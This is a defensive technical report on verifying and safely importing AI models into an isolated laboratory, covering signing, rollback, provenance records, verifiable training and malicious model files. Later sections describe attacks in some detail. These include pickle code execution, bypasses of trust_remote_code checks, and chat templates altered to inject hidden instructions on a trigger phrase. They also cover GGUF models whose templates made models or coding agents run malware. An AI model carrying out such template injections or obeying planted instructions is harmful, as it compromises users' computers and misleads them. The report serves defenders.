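A model signature prevents files from different releases of a model from being mixed, because the manifest lists all the files of a single release. It does not by itself prevent rollback, in which a distributor supplies an old release unaltered. The parts of the OMS format that Maruseac and colleagues list are digests, optional annotations and a signature, with no required version number or expiry date. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model may be true if the consumer has the right key, but it does not cover rollback.

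For container images, Tenable's *CVE-2024-23332* describes the problem in the Notary Project's system. Someone who controls a registry can serve outdated images, and a customer whose policy is "permissive" instead of "strict" may accept signatures that are no longer valid. To prevent this, publishers need to issue signatures that expire soon and periodically re-sign the images they still support, and customers need to enforce the expiry dates.

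Rollback is mainly a danger for the inference server and other programs in container images, because old model weights rarely have the kind of security flaw that a software patch fixes. It can still matter for a model that the publisher withdrew after finding a backdoor or poisoned training data.

### How The Update Framework works, and what an air gap does to it

TUF uses four small signed files to address freshness. The *root* file lists the keys that may sign the other three. The *targets* file lists the available software, with sizes and digests. The *snapshot* file gives the current version number of each targets file, and the *timestamp* file identifies the current snapshot. Every file has its own version number and expiry date.

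The Update Framework specifies the order in which a client checks them:

1. It notes the time and loads the root file that it already trusts.
2. It looks for the next root version, and accepts it only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it. It repeats this until there are no newer versions.
3. It checks that the final root has not expired.
4. It fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in turn. It rejects any with a bad signature, a lower version number than one it has seen before, or an expiry date in the past.
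5. It downloads the software and compares its digest with the targets file.

For example, if the first root file requires two signatures and the second requires three, the second file needs at least two valid signatures from the old keys and three from the new. Someone who steals only one old key therefore cannot produce a new root file that will be accepted.

Version numbers work well behind an air gap because a client that has accepted snapshot 12 refuses snapshot 11 without needing a network. This requires the client to keep a record of the version it accepted. A newly installed server has no such record and will accept any snapshot that is properly signed and has not expired, so the laboratory should keep the highest version numbers in its import log and copy the stored files to new machines.

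The root files are also manageable. If the isolated side holds version 5 and the current version is 9, the courier has to bring versions 6 through 9, because each version is used to verify the next. TUF therefore requires publishers to keep all the old versions available.

Expiry dates cause the real difficulty. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* gives the example of an update server that issues a fresh timestamp every week, whether or not there is new software. If a week passes without one, the client knows that something is wrong. Now suppose that a courier crosses the gap once every 30 days with a timestamp that lasts seven:

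30 − 7 = 23 days on which the isolated side has no valid timestamp

For at least 23 days out of 30, the isolated client cannot tell whether an attacker is withholding updates or the courier is not due yet. The same article calls the expiring timestamp the most controversial part of TUF, and finds no good answer to what software should do when it expires. The software could stop working or display a warning that people learn to ignore.

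Expiry checks also depend on the clock. An isolated network cannot reach an internet time server, and if its clock is behind or an insider sets it back, an expired file can look current. The TUF specification lists support for clocks that are meant to be wrong as an open question.

A private TUF server like Petrov's can issue a fresh timestamp every hour inside the air-gapped system. This protects isolated machines from an insider who puts back an old image, if the insider cannot use the server's signing keys. A fresh timestamp does not show that the laboratory has the publisher's latest release. The most workable way to check that is probably to run the full TUF check on the connected side immediately before each transfer, record the date, and set a maximum age after which staff must check again or stop using the software.

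### News of a revoked key

When a publisher learns that someone has stolen its key, it *revokes* the key, telling everyone to stop accepting it. In a discussion of *PEP 761*, a proposal to stop signing releases of the Python interpreter with the older PGP system, one participant took the proposal to mean that no signing mechanism can detect new revocations offline. It can only apply the revocations it already has.

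According to CNCF's *Notary Project announces Notation v1.3.0 and tspclient-go v1.0.0* (2025), Notation first checks online whether a certificate has been revoked, and if that service is unavailable it uses a published list of revoked certificates. Its trust policies enforce this check by default. Behind an air gap the online query fails, but the list is an ordinary signed file, so in principle staff could bring in a fresh one with each delivery.

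Sigstore's signing certificates are short-lived, so signers' keys rarely need to be revoked. However, a signature that an intruder makes through a hijacked account still verifies after the certificate expires, and the laboratory needs a blocklist of bad digests to catch it. Sigstore says that it does not handle compromised accounts and leaves recovery to the login provider. If a key belonging to one of its own services is compromised, Sigstore can revoke it through TUF and record the time of the compromise so that earlier signatures remain valid.

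Revocation can be slow even for connected computers. In spring 2026 OpenAI replaced its signing certificates for Mac software after each of two supply-chain attacks. The first involved the code library Axios. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that a thief with the certificate could make malicious code look like genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI allowed 30 days before completing the change, so that users could update. The second attack, through TanStack's code libraries, came on 11 May, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* set full revocation for 12 June. Meanwhile, Apple stopped approving new software under the old certificates, and OpenAI's review after the second attack found no sign of misuse.

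Because all imports pass through a connected staging machine, the laboratory can query the live revocation services there just before the transfer, then repeat the signature check on the isolated side to catch later changes. These checks don't cover models and images that are already inside. When a delivery brings new revocation lists or a new trusted root, staff should recheck everything in the isolated registry, because an image that passed earlier may now fail.

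### "Validly signed, so safe to run"

This conclusion holds only if the laboratory checked the signature with the right public key, only the publisher could use the matching private key, the publisher still endorses the release, and the publisher's systems were uncompromised when it signed.

The right key depends on what the laboratory wants to know. NVIDIA's catalogue lists a signed 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, about the size of the laboratory's model. The signature proves that NVIDIA published those files, not that they match Meta's release. A rule that accepts too many signers can also undermine the check. Petrov's sample policy accepts any identity on the company's internal code server, which is convenient for a demonstration but would let any project there sign any image. Sigstore claims to guarantee only that the signer logged in with a given account at a given time. The laboratory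 has to decide whether that account should be signing this model.

Attackers have used stolen signing keys many times. In 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, and malware signed with them appeared within days. Both certificates had expired, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows could still load the malware because it made an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. An expiry date gives no protection if the verifier doesn't enforce it. In the attack on the telephone-software company 3CX, a malicious installer was signed in the name of Trading Technologies, whose discontinued program was still on its own website, according to MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*.

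An isolated site can determine only as of its last delivery whether the publisher has revoked a release or replaced it with a newer one.

A signature can be valid even when the publisher's build system has been compromised, as the TanStack attack shows. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, reports that attackers published 84 malicious packages under TanStack's identity. The infection then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. There was no long-lived key to steal, so the attackers ran code on the machine that was building a release, took the login token from its memory, and signed through Sigstore as TanStack. The signed records named the correct repository and workflow. A laboratory that checked for exactly the right signer would therefore have accepted all 84 packages, even with a better trust root or a stricter identity rule.

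A signature, like a digest, does not protect against poisoning during training. Google, which helped build the OpenSSF tool, says that signing during training and verifying before each use lets people trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". The training data could still be poisoned even if that assumption holds. The Coalition for Secure AI is more careful, and says that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

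### Who signs

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. It uses an ordinary certificate, whereas IBM signs its Granite models with a Sigstore identity. IBM still labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing procedures. When the OpenSSF tool reached version 1.0, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had intended.

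Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models or container images in 2025 or 2026. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) found that concrete measurements of the newer signing systems were lacking, so it used download figures and mentions in public code instead. Both were rising for Sigstore, but they measure interest rather than the share of artefacts that are signed.

Older studies found few signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 finding that about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, listed a signature. In a 2023 study, 0.5% of PyPI packages and 0.1% of those on npm, its JavaScript counterpart, had signed releases in their GitHub repositories. Another study that year found a similarly low rate on Hugging Face. Many of the PyPI signatures were useless, for example because nobody could find the public key.

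These figures predate the OpenSSF format, and the signing rate for models may now be higher. A laboratory should still expect many models to arrive unsigned, so a missing signature alone is weak evidence of tampering. It is much stronger evidence when the publisher normally signs, because an attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete it. The import log should record which publishers sign their releases, and staff should reject an unsigned file from any of them until they know why the signature is missing.

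## Records of how a model or image was made

A valid signature shows who vouched for a file but not how it was made. A laboratory can verify NVIDIA's signature on NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1, for example, without learning whether the company converted the weights, retrained them or re-uploaded them unchanged. A *provenance record* provides this information in a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs someone made an artefact.

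The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three claims that a signed statement can make about a model: that it has a certain digest, that someone made it by a certain process from certain inputs, or that it has a certain property, such as a benchmark score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature on a provenance record therefore proves only that A made the statement, and the consumer must still trust that A was honest and knew what happened. The coalition leaves it to consumers to decide whose statements to accept, and to trust a signer less after a false statement.

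### What a provenance record contains

Most provenance records use the in-toto layout, which also forms the innermost layer of an OpenSSF model signature. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into a *subject* (the artefacts it describes), a *predicate type* (the kind of claim) and a *predicate* (the claim itself). Verifiers match the subject by digest alone, so renaming a file doesn't affect the match. If a statement lists several digests made with different hash functions, one match is enough. A laboratory should therefore set its tools to accept only SHA-256 or a similarly strong function, because otherwise a file with a colliding MD5 digest could be accepted.

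SLSA, the project that sets standards for build records, defines the usual predicate for software. The main fields in SLSA provenance are:

- *Build type*: the procedure that ran.
- *External parameters*: settings chosen by whoever requested the build, such as the source repository and branch.
- *Resolved dependencies*: the files that the build fetched, with their digests.
- *Builder*: the platform that ran the build, including the hardware and people that a verifier has to trust.
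- *Run details*: an identifier for the run, and its start and finish times.

SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted and requires the consumer to check them. If an attacker copies the source code of an inference server, adds malware, and builds it on the same public platform that the real publisher uses, the platform will issue a correctly signed record. Only the repository name will be wrong, and the laboratory will notice this only if it has written down which repository to expect.

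Docker has a build tool that can produce these records for container images. How much a record is worth depends on how well the platform protects it, which SLSA's *Build* grades in four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record exists, possibly unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
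| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

Level 3 is meant to prevent the kind of token theft behind the TanStack attack.

Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, so the record for ordinary software might omit a small library. A training-run record in the same format could omit a dataset, which is where an attacker would put poisoned examples.

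### Bills of materials, and one example

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components inside a program or container image. Anchore's *Replacing the JSIG Authorized Software List with SBOMs*, a vendor's article for classified sites, recommends making the SBOM on the connected side, carrying it across, and scanning it on the isolated side for as long as the system is authorised. Staff can then look for newly reported flaws without unpacking the image again.

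An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) extends the list to datasets, parent models and training settings. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* warns that many of these facts can be captured reliably only during training or the build. A laboratory that receives a finished model without this information usually can't reconstruct it.

Suppose that a contractor fine-tunes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on maintenance reports for the laboratory, then quantises the result to four bits per weight. A short record, combining provenance with a bill of materials, might contain:

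| Field | Entry | What the laboratory can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Model name and manifest digest D | Hash the delivered files |
| Parent model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with its digest | Compare the digest with Meta's release |
| Training data | Maintenance reports, version 3, with a digest | Hash and read the data, if the contractor supplies it |
| Other models used | A model that wrote 2,000 practice questions | Nothing directly |
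| Code and environment | Version of the training script, digest of its container image | Inspect both, without knowing that they ran |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seed | Whether they are plausible |
| Conversion | Quantisation program, version, four bits | Repeat it, if the contractor supplies the unquantised model |
| Builder and dates | The contractor's cluster, 3–5 June | The signature on the record |
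| Licence | Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 | Read the terms |

The laboratory can confirm the first row completely. The parent's digest shows that the contractor named a real Meta release, but the contractor could have copied the digest into the record and started from something else. The laboratory has to take the contractor's word for most of the other rows.

The record is still useful. If a dataset or parent model later turns out to be poisoned, staff can use its digest to find every model derived from it. The contractor's signature also ties them to any false statement in the record.

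### Rebuilding an image to check it

Some software builds are *reproducible*, meaning that anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same output, bit for bit. Independent parties can then rebuild the software and compare their digests with the published file's, so nobody has to trust the original builder. If one build machine was compromised, its output won't match the others.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. Apache, the open-source foundation, lists details that can end up in the output: the time of the build, the user's name, the machine's hostname and address, file paths, tool versions and the build number. Developers can remove these details or set them to standard values. *Reproducible Builds & Supply Chain Integrity* describes StageX, a Linux distribution that rejects any package that is not reproducible. Several maintainers must rebuild every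 artefact on different hardware before anyone signs it.

The benefit depends on the rebuilders being independent. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one of them, the chance of compromising three is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

But SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* points out that rebuilders who run the same pipeline software may share a flaw that lets an attacker compromise them all, and the chance of that is then close to 1% again. SLSA accepts reproducible builds as one way to meet its requirements but doesn't demand them, partly because closed-source owners would have to show their code to outsiders or maintain several separate build systems.

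A laboratory can often rebuild the open-source server in an inference image, but it can only repackage the closed-source GPU libraries that the server calls. Reproducibility does not protect against malicious source code, since every honest rebuilder will produce the same malicious program.

### Why trained models rarely rebuild exactly

Training a model resembles building software, with data and code as inputs and weights as the output. However, rebuilding a model to check it is much harder than rebuilding software.

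Most publishers of open-weight models do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training. Even with the data, an outsider would have to pay for the whole training run again, and the resulting weights would probably differ slightly from the published ones.

The difference comes from rounding. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that computers store most numbers in training only approximately, and round after nearly every operation. The order of an addition can therefore change its result. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits:

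(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Chips also differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and how they generate random numbers. Many training programs have a "deterministic" mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine but does not guarantee the same result on a different one.

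These rounding differences are tiny at first, but they carry forward because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. An auditor who gets a different digest at the end can't tell whether the cause was harmless rounding or a small deliberate change.

### Training that outsiders can check

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) overcame the arithmetic problem for small models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, they reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the larger of their two models had only 117 million parameters.

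The most complete result so far is Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) using 48 H100 GPUs over about 28 days. It performed every addition in a fixed order, made the random numbers depend only on a seed and a position, and kept the data in the same order regardless of how many machines took part. It published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, a consumer NVIDIA card or an Apple computer, and should get the same bits.

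Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical. Gensyn's figures for an eight-GPU server work out at about 5,000 tokens a second for each GPU, which gives:

400 billion ÷ 5,000 per second = 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years

Gensyn's solution is to have many auditors each certify some of the 80,957 steps. A single falsified step stays hidden until someone replays it, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how many of the steps the auditors cover.

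The method is also expensive. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software, and Gensyn could afford only a tenth of the training text used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a standard set of language tests, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. The laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model is about 44 times larger than Open-1B. The library that makes the arithmetic repeatable is proprietary, so auditors must use Gensyn's own software to check its training run unless someone writes an independent version.

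Donaghy and colleagues argue that exact replay can detect a backdoor that a trainer inserted with undisclosed data. This is an advance over a signed statement, but it doesn't help if the declared data is itself poisoned, since the auditor will reproduce the poisoned training exactly. Most of Open-1B's text came from public web collections, to which Gensyn added only light filtering.

Other methods accept less certainty at lower cost. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, along with hashes of the data, and replay a random sample of steps. They tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. If each step has probability *p* of a replay and the trainer falsified *k* steps, the chance that the replays miss all of them is:

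(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1%, a trainer who falsified 500 steps would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one who falsified 10 would escape about 90% of the time. The fingerprints add another check, but a few falsified steps are still hard to catch, and a backdoor may need only a few poisoned examples. The practical version also assumes that a dishonest trainer cannot alter or imitate a disguised recording program on the trainer's own machine.

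*ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with outsourced fine-tuning, is the closest match for the contractor in the example. The trainer seals a log of measurements taken during training, and the auditor uses them to choose which intervals to replay. A prototype worked on a 7-billion-parameter model. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing intervals this way reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% when the trainer had changed the learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates where the measurements did not flag them.

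Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that a training run was correct without revealing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds this much harder than proving that a finished model produced a given answer. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as resource-intensive and difficult to use at the scale of large models.

None of these methods work on a model like Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct after its release, because the trainer has to keep the necessary records during training. For now, a laboratory importing a large model must rely on the publisher's account of how it was made.

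### A gate that reads the records

Records only protect a system if something rejects files that lack them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that every artefact must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate works in four stages:

1. It checks the file format and refuses formats that can run code when a program loads them.
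2. It verifies any signatures and provenance records.
3. It scans the packages and model files.
4. If the organisation has suitable tools, it considers evidence from a trial run, such as an attempt to contact an outside server.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact, and logs the reason. In the paper's example, a team downloads a third-party model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If a trial load then starts unexpected processes, the gate blocks it.

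Quarantine is a sensible default, since many honest publishers provide no signed records. But a person must review each quarantined import, and if the gate quarantines most imports, reviewers will be under pressure to approve them. Tan and colleagues plan to measure this workload along with false alarms, but so far they have published a design without test results. They plan to measure coverage by counting the attack steps at which at least one rule fires, which is an easier standard to meet than stopping the attack. They acknowledge that a gate of this kind cannot fully detect a backdoor in the weights.

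Mikhalev (*AI-BOM at Admission*, 2026) built and tested a narrower gate for an air-gapped Kubernetes cluster. Sixteen image tags, the admission rules and all the signatures entered the cluster in one signed file. OpenSSF's *Announcing Zarf 1.0* (2026) describes a packaging tool for the same kind of delivery, with improved package signing.

Inside the cluster, Mikhalev's policy admits model weights only if all of these hold:

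- They come from the internal registry, and the request names them by digest.
- The operator's key has signed them.
- They have an AIBOM signed with the same key.
- The AIBOM declares a licence that the site allows, either Apache 2.0 or MIT.

The test used seven deployments, one acceptable and six with planted faults. The cluster admitted the acceptable one and refused each of the others under the rule it broke. One had no signature, another was signed with an untrusted key, and another had no AIBOM. A fourth was refused because its AIBOM listed version 3 of the GPL, a licence the site does not allow. That model was signed with the trusted key, so a gate that checked only signatures would have admitted it.

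The test shows that a cluster can enforce rules about a model's contents without a network connection, but not that the contents match the AIBOM. The gate reads the licence that someone typed into the record, and would accept a false entry if the operator signed it. Because one key signs both the models and their AIBOMs, anyone who stole it could satisfy every listed rule that depends on a signature. The cluster was also not fully isolated during the recorded test. Data could still leave through DNS, the system that looks up internet names, until Mikhalev closed that route two days later, on 20 October.

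A laboratory could use the same mechanism to require a named parent model or an approved dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI places such automated policies at the highest of its three maturity levels. It cautions that organisations will often deal with suppliers who offer only a basic signature, and will need rules for those cases.

### Published by one firm, derived from another's model

A gate's policy also has to specify what counts as a model's origin. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models in *Models don't have passports*. Of 46 Nemotron models in one catalogue, 27 have documented Qwen weights from the Chinese company Alibaba as their base, 10 use NVIDIA's own weights and nine use Meta's Llama. NVIDIA trained another model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, from a DeepSeek model that was itself based on Qwen.

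AceReason-Nemotron-7B would pass a rule that admits only models from American publishers, because NVIDIA is American, but it would fail a rule that excludes models with Chinese base weights. The file's digest and signature don't help a site choose between the two rules.

Judging by publisher or country can be reasonable. A publisher can be sued, sanctioned or held to a contract, and a signature makes its identity fairly easy to check, while information about lineage usually depends on what the publisher discloses. Some laws and procurement rules also depend on the supplier's nationality, and a laboratory bound by them has to apply them whatever the technical history. Chang and colleagues accept that a publisher's home country matters for sanctions, jurisdiction and industrial policy.

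Their objection is that a country label often stands in for other risks. One is that a foreign company might read users' data, change the model remotely or switch it off. These risks depend on who hosts and updates the model, and an air gap removes most of them when the laboratory runs the weights itself. Another is that the model has inherited a flaw or a backdoor. This risk comes with the weights, and some backdoors survive further training by a new publisher. For an isolated system, lineage is therefore a better guide than a country label to the technical risk that remains, although it cannot show whether a particular model has a backdoor.

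Lineage is also hard to verify independently. Chang and colleagues compared models using two *fingerprinting* methods, one based mainly on the weights and the other on the model's outputs. For each Nemotron model, they calculated the share of its closest matches in a catalogue that were Qwen models. With the output-based method, this share averaged 28.1% for Nemotron models built on Qwen, 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those built on Llama. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue. The weight-based method put the three groups in the same order.

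These averages support the documented history but are a poor basis for judging a single model. Individual results ranged from 0% to 54% for the Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for NVIDIA's own, so the two groups overlap heavily. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data, which may make a model behave like Qwen without containing any Qwen weights. The study comes from Cisco and VAIL, which make the two fingerprinting tools, and they too treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not proof of descent.

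A laboratory can put the publisher and the parent models in separate fields of its import record and apply a different rule to each. Where the law restricts suppliers, the publisher field determines whether a model complies. The parent models can determine how much testing a model needs, and the laboratory can quarantine a model with no stated parent until its publisher explains where the weights came from.

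## Malicious code inside model files

A model file can contain a program that takes over the computer when someone loads the model, even if the provenance record correctly names the model's parents and training data. The fourth of the laboratory's five questions is whether any file will run unwanted instructions. This depends partly on the file's format and partly on the software that opens it.

### Where data becomes code

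*Data* means values that a program reads, such as the 70.6 billion numbers in the laboratory's model. *Executable code* means instructions that a computer carries out. The same bytes can be either, depending on how the receiving program uses them. A word processor treats the words "delete all files" as data, but a program that runs typed commands might act on them.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into data-based and code-based. Data-based formats, such as safetensors and GGUF, limit a file to a fixed layout of values. Files in code-based formats, such as pickle, contain instructions for rebuilding the model.

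Even when the weights are in a data-only format, malicious code can enter through an accompanying script, a configuration file that specifies a function to run, or a chat template. It can also enter through a bug in the program that reads the weights.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Most AI software uses the programming language Python, which has a built-in tool called pickle for *serialisation*. Serialisation means writing an object in memory to a file so that a program can load it again. A pickle file contains a sequence of small instructions, and Python rebuilds the object by carrying them out in order.

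Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe how a function call gets into this sequence:

1. When a developer saves a model, each part of it can supply the name of a function and the values to pass to it. A block of weights might supply a function that reads numbers from disk, along with a file name.
2. Pickle writes the function's name and the values into the file.
3. When someone loads the file, Python finds the named function.
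4. Python calls the function with the stored values and uses the result as part of the model.

Pickle does not restrict step 3 to functions related to models. An attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. Testing the model's answers cannot prevent this attack, because the model has to be loaded before it can be tested.

Attackers use this method. The security company Rapid7 found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer. Kellas and colleagues cite other malicious files that stole passwords or opened a command line for the attacker.

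People have warned publicly about pickle since 2011, but it remains in use. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model, and 21% offered no other format. Among popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The samples differ, so these figures don't measure a trend exactly, but newer models seem to use pickle less often.

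Developers of large language models now mostly release their weights as safetensors or GGUF files, but a fine-tuned version can still include a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned copies of recent models with an extra pickle file that held the training settings. The laboratory's contractor could likewise deliver 30 safetensors files and one small pickle file, which would be the dangerous one to open.

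### What safetensors and GGUF remove

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle. As PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains, a file is a text header followed by raw numbers. The header gives the type, shape and position of each *tensor*, or block of weights. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a correctly written reader only copies numbers into memory. The reader also rejects headers over 100 MB, which prevents a malformed file from using up memory.

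EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes an outside audit that Hugging Face ordered with two other AI organisations. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the report of that audit, listed no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. The software did not properly compare the header with the size of the data, so anyone could add bytes to a file without making it invalid. An attacker could make a safetensors file that was also a valid ZIP archive, and two programs might then read different contents from it. The current rules on the documentation site Docs.rs require the header to account for every byte of the data.

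GGUF packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template into a single file. Volunteers use it for most compressed models, including mradermacher's copies of Llama 3.3. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) reports more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF does not have pickle's function calls either, but a GGUF file always carries more than weights, and common readers ignore any extra bytes at the end.

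### Scripts and configuration files

On 7 May 2026, a repository impersonating OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output, then downloaded a password-stealing program and ran it on Windows computers. The function that did this had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum.

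The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. The attack did not depend on the weights, so a safe weight format would not have stopped it. The script had to fetch the malicious program from the internet, so an isolated computer would have been a poor target, but the internet-connected staging machine would have been a good one.

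Some models need their own code to load. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to refuse such code unless the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. In *diffusers*, a library for models that generate images, video and audio, this safeguard failed in several ways, including the split-second race between check and download. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all of these failures to one design mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step, so any code that the check missed and the later step found would run without the user's approval.

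Loading a model from a local copy also bypassed the check, and this matters more to an isolated site. The library skipped the check because there was nothing to download. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) lists two variants that start from a local copy. In one, the library fetches the attacker's code from an online repository, which would fail behind an air gap. In the other, it runs code files stored in the copied folder, which needs no network. An isolated site always loads from a local copy, so the check would not have protected it against such files.

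Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. An isolated site gets this fix only when somebody carries it in, so staff need to know which version their inference image contains. Zaban and Shani reported a related flaw in *transformers*, the Hugging Face library for text models. An attacker can exploit it only by changing an online repository while someone is loading from it, so it threatens the connected side.

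A configuration file can cause code to run if the program loading it calls whatever functions the file names. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok libraries. All three used Hydra, a tool that builds the objects named in a configuration. Hydra would call any function named there, though the libraries' developers seem to have expected only the names of model components.

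Uni2TS and FlexTok use only safetensors for their weights, but an attacker could still put malicious code in the configuration file that accompanies a Uni2TS model, or in the header of a FlexTok safetensors file, which has room for descriptive text. The safetensors reader did not run this text, but FlexTok passed it to Hydra, which did.

All three developers responded with lists of permitted components. Unit 42 had seen no attacks through these flaws by December 2025. However, it found that almost 50 libraries for Hugging Face models use Hydra in some way, so other libraries may have the same weakness. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes another NeMo flaw that let a malicious model run code when a user imported it.

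Common inference servers already include the code for Llama models, so Meta's weights for the laboratory's main model need no scripts of their own. Staff should leave behind any Python or batch file in the folder, or find out why it is there, which covers most of the risk for this model.

### Chat templates

The chat template that formats each message for the model is usually a small program with conditions and loops, written in a language called Jinja2. It runs every time the model answers.

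In 2024, researchers reported that the library llama-cpp-python ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could run commands on the computer. Confining templates to a restricted environment fixes this, but a template can still add instructions to the text that the model receives, because templates are designed to add text.

To measure what such instructions can do, Fogel and colleagues altered the templates in GGUF files, but not the weights, so that a hidden instruction appeared whenever a user's message contained a chosen phrase. Without the phrase, the altered template produced the same text as the original.

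Across 18 models and four inference programs, the phrase reduced the average accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15%. With a different instruction, the models put the attacker's web address in their answers more than 80% of the time. Fogel and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality when the phrase was absent, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change. Hugging Face's automated scans did not detect the altered files. Filters that inspect users' messages did not help, because the hidden instruction was never part of a message.

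A malicious template has much the same effect as a backdoor in the weights, but it is far easier to inspect because it is readable text. The malicious addition was fewer than ten lines long, and templates can run to hundreds. A tired reviewer might overlook it, but a program that compares the template with the original publisher's copy would detect it.

Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files. Most files therefore reuse a common template, and a site could probably keep a list of approved ones easily. Even more simply, the laboratory can discard the template inside a volunteer's compressed copy and configure the inference server to use Meta's.

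### Unused bytes and the November 2026 scan

Attackers combined a poisoned template with a hidden program in November 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and finding five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026), an article on a Hong Kong news site, reports that downloads rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the last of the models on 29 November. The number of people affected may be lower than the number of downloads.

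Two accounts had uploaded the five models:

- *Mir2k* published two models with a Windows remote access trojan after the last tensor. GGUF readers load only the parts of the file that the header lists, so the models worked normally and the trojan did nothing. On 26 November the account changed the templates so that the models began each answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.
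- *timdedid* published three models with no hidden program. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template told the model to download and run a script. This was aimed at coding agents, which can run commands themselves.

Behind an air gap, timdedid's method fails because the agent cannot reach the script. Mir2k's trojan would cross the gap inside the model, but it runs only if a user runs the command on a Windows computer that holds the model file. This version would therefore not have affected a laboratory that serves its models from Linux machines.

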